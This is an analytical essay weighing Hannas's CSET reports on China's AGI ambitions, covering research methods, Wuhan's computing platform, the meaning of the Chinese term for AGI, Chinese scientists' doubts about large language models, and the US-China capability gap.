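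The best recent evidence for Hannas concerns distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude. These are accusations by competitors, but if they are right, the companies cheaply obtained capabilities that their American rivals had spent heavily to develop, as Hannas says China does. Distillation can save a company time and money without being the source of everything its model can do, so this is evidence for the weak form. Distillation also requires no talent programme or association of overseas scientists, so Hannas's proposals for restricting those would not stop it.

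## Do official plans and papers show how close China is to AGI?

Hannas uses published sources to argue that China is serious about building AGI and is trying more routes to it than the United States. Plans, speeches and papers can show what people intend, but they are much less useful for judging whether those people will succeed.

### What the CSET reports claim

*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) profiled about 30 Chinese organisations. It did not rule out that their work would lead to human-level AI, but did not treat this as "especially probable". Hannas's larger 2023 study for CSET, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, concluded that Chinese claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

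Three more reports followed in 2025. In January, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected leading Chinese scientists' doubts about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, as a route to AGI. In May, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) presented Wuhan as a test bed for AI that learns from its surroundings. In December, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar case for AI that acts and learns through robots, drones and other physical systems. Hannas discussed that work in February 2026 in the ChinaPower Podcast episode *China's Embodied AI* (2026).

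None of these reports gives a date for Chinese AGI. Chang did tell Kuo (2024), in *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI*, that China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 was "plausible, even probable". But that was her own view, and a country could lead the world in AI without having AGI.

### How the 2023 study chose its papers

The 2023 study gives the fullest account of Hannas's method. He and three colleagues began with abilities that AI seemed to lack, such as common sense and continual learning, and with technologies that might supply them. They sorted these into twelve categories, wrote Chinese and English search terms for each, and searched databases of scientific papers and the open internet. They found about 500 documents, nearly all from 2018 to 2022. They then removed pure neuroscience and set aside many papers on brain-computer interfaces for another study.

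Next, they used a points system to pick the most interesting third. A paper earned two points if the team's subject expert considered it significant, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. Any paper with three points qualified. They then searched for other work by the researchers who wrote these papers. This added about 130 more and brought the total, after the removals, to 506.

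The team then searched by funding codes, major conferences, related papers and the names of leading scientists from earlier CSET research. Several rounds of pruning left 850 papers. The team identified about 1,760 Chinese authors, 245 of whom had at least two papers, and linked them to 370 Chinese institutions and 62 foreign ones. They judged that Chinese scientists were working on every area thought to support general AI, and that Beijing was the main centre.

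This was careful work, but some of the findings follow partly from how the team searched. Ten scientists had seven or more papers each. The same people had appeared in the team's earlier research, which Hannas and his co-authors treat as further support. But they had searched by name for leading scientists from that research, so some were bound to appear again.

The figure for Beijing is also too high. The team credits five institutions there with 587 papers, or 70 per cent of the total, but it added up the five separate counts, so a paper with authors at two of the institutions is counted twice. Such overlap is probably common. For example, Xu Bo, one of the ten scientists, runs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and is a dean at the academy's university, and both are among the five. Beijing would very likely still come first without the double counting.

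A bigger limitation is that the team had nothing to compare the 850 papers with. The categories include computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and generative models, which laboratories everywhere study, often without aiming for AGI. The team also left out thousands of Chinese papers on routine applications, so the 850 cannot show how much of China's research is aimed at general AI. Hannas and his co-authors accept this, and describe the collection as a check on Chinese claims, not a sample of Chinese AI. They also admit that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements behind it, and warn that countries tend not to publish strategic research, which would make the count too low.

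### Four claims that need different evidence

It is easy to come away from these reports thinking that China is close to AGI, because four claims tend to run together:

- **Chinese leaders want AGI.** Plans and speeches can support this, as long as the words mean what they seem to mean.
- **Money and researchers are following.** This calls for budgets, grants, hiring and trends in publication. A plan is weak evidence, because it records what officials hope will happen.
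- **The research is good.** Citations, competitive conferences and expert readers all help to show this, and it helps even more if other laboratories can reproduce the results.
- **The route will work.** Only a working system that outsiders can test would show this.

Hannas has good evidence of China's ambition and activity. He has less evidence about the quality of the research, which the 2023 team judged by publishing venues and its own reading of the papers. He has very little evidence that brain-inspired or embodied AI will produce AGI, and he and his co-authors concede in the December 2025 report that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI".

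Funding for robots shows why these claims should be considered separately. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, put disclosed investment in embodied AI at about 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. Some of it went to makers of robotic hands, joints and touch sensors. The money has followed the policy, but these investors may only want to sell robot parts. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, lists economic growth and military power among the benefits that Chinese policymakers see in embodied AI, and includes AGI only as a possible benefit.

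### What stands behind Wuhan's plan

In May 2021, the Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform", intended as a basis for AGI under China's own control. Hannas and colleagues see this as half of a project that could spread across the country. The other half is a "social simulator", a virtual society of software agents meant to help officials manage real society. A Peking University institute, set up in Wuhan in 2022, is developing the simulator.

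The evidence of investment is solid. A computing centre opened in Wuhan in the same month with 100 petaflops, or 100,000 trillion calculations a second, and had reached 400 by September 2024. That capacity is useful but not enormous. On paper, each of the 2,048 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 manages roughly one petaflop, so the centre has perhaps a fifth of the capacity of that one cluster. Wuhan has other centres, and Hannas and his co-authors cite a projection that the city would reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025. But the headline of the December 2024 newspaper article they cite for it put the whole province at just over 10,000.

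The centre had signed up 270 users by March 2023 and was reportedly serving 300 companies by September 2024. Local projects include gene sequencing and software for interpreting satellite images. These are sensible uses of a computing centre, but they don't require or demonstrate AGI.

There is much less evidence of results. The centre hosts Zidong Taichu, a large model whose reasoning a local newspaper described as closer to human thinking. The simulator had reached version 1.0 by October 2024, and in March 2025 a researcher on the project said it builds a virtual society of millions of people. These accounts come from developers and the local press, and Hannas and his co-authors cite no outside test of whether the simulator's predictions are correct. They cite an international ranking that placed Wuhan's supercomputing centre first on one task and second on another, but the ranking measures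 how fast the hardware searches networks of data.

Hannas and his co-authors also say that a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, confirms state backing for the simulator. The passage they quote invites research on realistic simulations with many agents but doesn't mention Wuhan, so it shows that the state wanted to fund this kind of work without showing that it was funding this project. There is good evidence that Wuhan has bought and used computing power, but not that it is rolling out AGI.

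According to CSET, Newsweek profiled the Wuhan report, but a profile doesn't independently confirm a report's findings. It is also worth checking who wrote the profile, because Tatlow, who edited the 2021 book with Hannas, has written about Chinese AI for Newsweek. The Wuhan report's notes cite her 2023 Newsweek article on American grants to Zhu Songchun, the Peking University institute's chief scientist.

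### The case against reading plans literally

Chinese local officials have good reasons to promise more than they expect to deliver. Once Beijing names a priority, they want to be seen responding to it, and institutes that use Beijing's terms have a better chance of a grant. Some of the activity that follows may be existing work under a new name.

Hannas's own evidence gives this objection some support. A humanoid robot centre that opened in Beijing in November 2023 became an "embodied intelligent robot" centre when the state upgraded it a year later. In March 2025, Premier Li Qiang put embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time, and about ten provinces and cities had included it or intelligent robots in theirs. Hannas and colleagues also found a fairly steady rise in embodied AI papers after early 2023, but they searched titles and abstracts for that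 phrase and its variants, so a robotics laboratory that started calling its existing work "embodied" would have raised the count. This doesn't prove that relabelling is common, but it can't be ruled out from the plans or paper counts.

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, creates another difficulty because it can also mean general-purpose AI. A city that announces a platform for it may want a machine that matches the human mind, or just software that can do many jobs. Wuhan's platform, which has hundreds of business customers, looks more like an attempt at general-purpose software.

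In 2022, Hannas and colleagues made much the same point after examining hundreds of Chinese documents, arguing that the Chinese term had "no necessary connection" to the human-like attributes that people elsewhere attach to AGI. He and Chang later told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of documents and that the Chinese and English terms were interchangeable, saying "Both sides are talking the same endgame." Chinese writers do often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term, and usage may well have changed once ChatGPT made AGI a popular subject. But this does not settle what officials meant by the term in the national AI plan of 2017 or the Wuhan plan of 2021.

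Hannas has a reasonable reply to the broader charge of taking plans at face value. He and his co-authors called the 2017 plan "aspirational" themselves, then looked for papers and funding notices. The 2023 study found that many of the scientists who talk about AGI also publish on the problems they say stand in its way. Funding notices are also better evidence than officials' stated ambitions, because they at least suggest that someone means to pay for the work.

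Even so, funding notices are a poor guide to how much China spends. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows the exact amount. From the number of items in government funding documents, he estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of state spending on AGI may go to alternatives to large models. But items can differ hugely in size. If six items each provided 100 million yuan for large models and four each provided 1 million for brain-inspired research, the alternatives would account for 40 per cent of the items but less than 1 per cent of the money.

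### Is there a race to AGI?

Other writers, responding to the wider American debate rather than to Hannas's reports, disagree about whether Chinese leaders are pursuing AGI at all. In September 2025, Kristy Loke, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, called the story of a race misleading because Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing in other ways, partly because of the constraints on their industry. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, says in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that people consistently overestimate China's AI, partly because of the 2017 plan. Hannas relies on the same plan as evidence of China's aims.

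The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* also supports Hannas and, much like him, combines policy documents with company behaviour. Part of its evidence is a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty. But Alibaba sells cloud computing and has a commercial interest in promoting AGI, so his statement is not the best guide to what the Communist Party believes. In *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) support Hannas on a narrower point, finding that Beijing expects true dominance in AI to come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world.

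Part of the disagreement is about whom "China" refers to. For example, Zhu Songchun can sincerely want AGI while a provincial official wants a robot factory. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* recommends asking what people mean by "AGI" and "China", and describes a Chinese online community for which "AGI" mostly stands for Western glamour and quick money. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, not whether or when it will arrive.

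In the December 2025 report, Hannas and his co-authors respond to critics such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who think American companies are too fixated on AGI while China concentrates on applications. They argue that influential Chinese scientists and policymakers see no conflict between the two, because AI that works in factories and homes gains the experience it needs to become general. The view is coherent, and some Chinese scientists clearly hold it, but it lets Hannas count nearly any robot project as a step towards AGI, even one whose backers only want to build cars more cheaply.

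### The scientists' doubts about large models

The scientists in the January 2025 report disagree more than its conclusions suggest. Tang Jie, founder of the LLM company Zhipu, thought that making models larger still had a long way to go, but that human-level AI would need contact with the physical world. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wanted to combine large models with brain-inspired and embodied systems. Zhu was much harsher, comparing China's LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. He said they could not lead to AGI, partly because they lacked causal and mathematical reasoning.

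Zhu runs a Beijing institute founded on the belief that LLMs are a dead end, so he was also defending his own programme. Tang's doubts are more convincing because he builds LLMs.

Hannas and colleagues looked for the same doubts in scientific papers. They found 78 papers, kept 63 and listed 24 as examples of Chinese research on the faults of LLMs. Zhu is an author of six of the 24. Judging by their titles, several others are about making LLMs work better, and scientists who do that work have not necessarily given up on LLMs.

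Hannas and his co-authors took a view closer to Zhu's than to Tang's. They wrote that LLMs had no explicit mechanism for reasoning or for separating facts from inventions, and that there was no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge. In July 2025, Hannas told The Washington Times that larger models alone would not produce human-level AI, that developers would need to add modules and eventually a body, and that China understood this.

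Zhu's complaint about mathematical reasoning no longer holds, because by the end of 2026 large models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Hannas could fairly reply that developers had also used reinforcement learning to train the models to reason, rather than only making them larger. But developers added this training to LLMs, and American companies did much of the work, which weakens his warning that those companies had bet on a single approach. Success in mathematics does not settle the scientists' other doubts, such as whether these models understand the physical world.

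### How close is China?

Tests of finished models are much better evidence of China's position than plans are. According to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Stanford researchers concluded in 2026 that China had nearly erased the American lead. By December, the best models with freely downloadable weights were Chinese, though they were some months behind the leading American models. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the strongest of the Chinese ones. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

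The gap in computing power is much wider. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power and the race to AGI were all that mattered. He said American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The gap makes the quality of Chinese models more impressive, and gives Chinese scientists a practical reason to seek methods that need less computing power.

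So far, brain-inspired systems have not closed the gap. In 2025, Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, a computer with more than 2 billion artificial neurons. Its makers compared it to a macaque's brain, but the number of neurons measures the machine's size rather than its intelligence. The same year, the Institute of Automation released SpikingBrain, a language model that imitates the way neurons fire. It processes very long texts quickly, but its developers built the smaller version from an existing Alibaba LLM and reported general abilities only comparable to those of ordinary models. China has come close to the American frontier mainly through LLMs from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, rather than through the alternative routes that Hannas has followed most closely.
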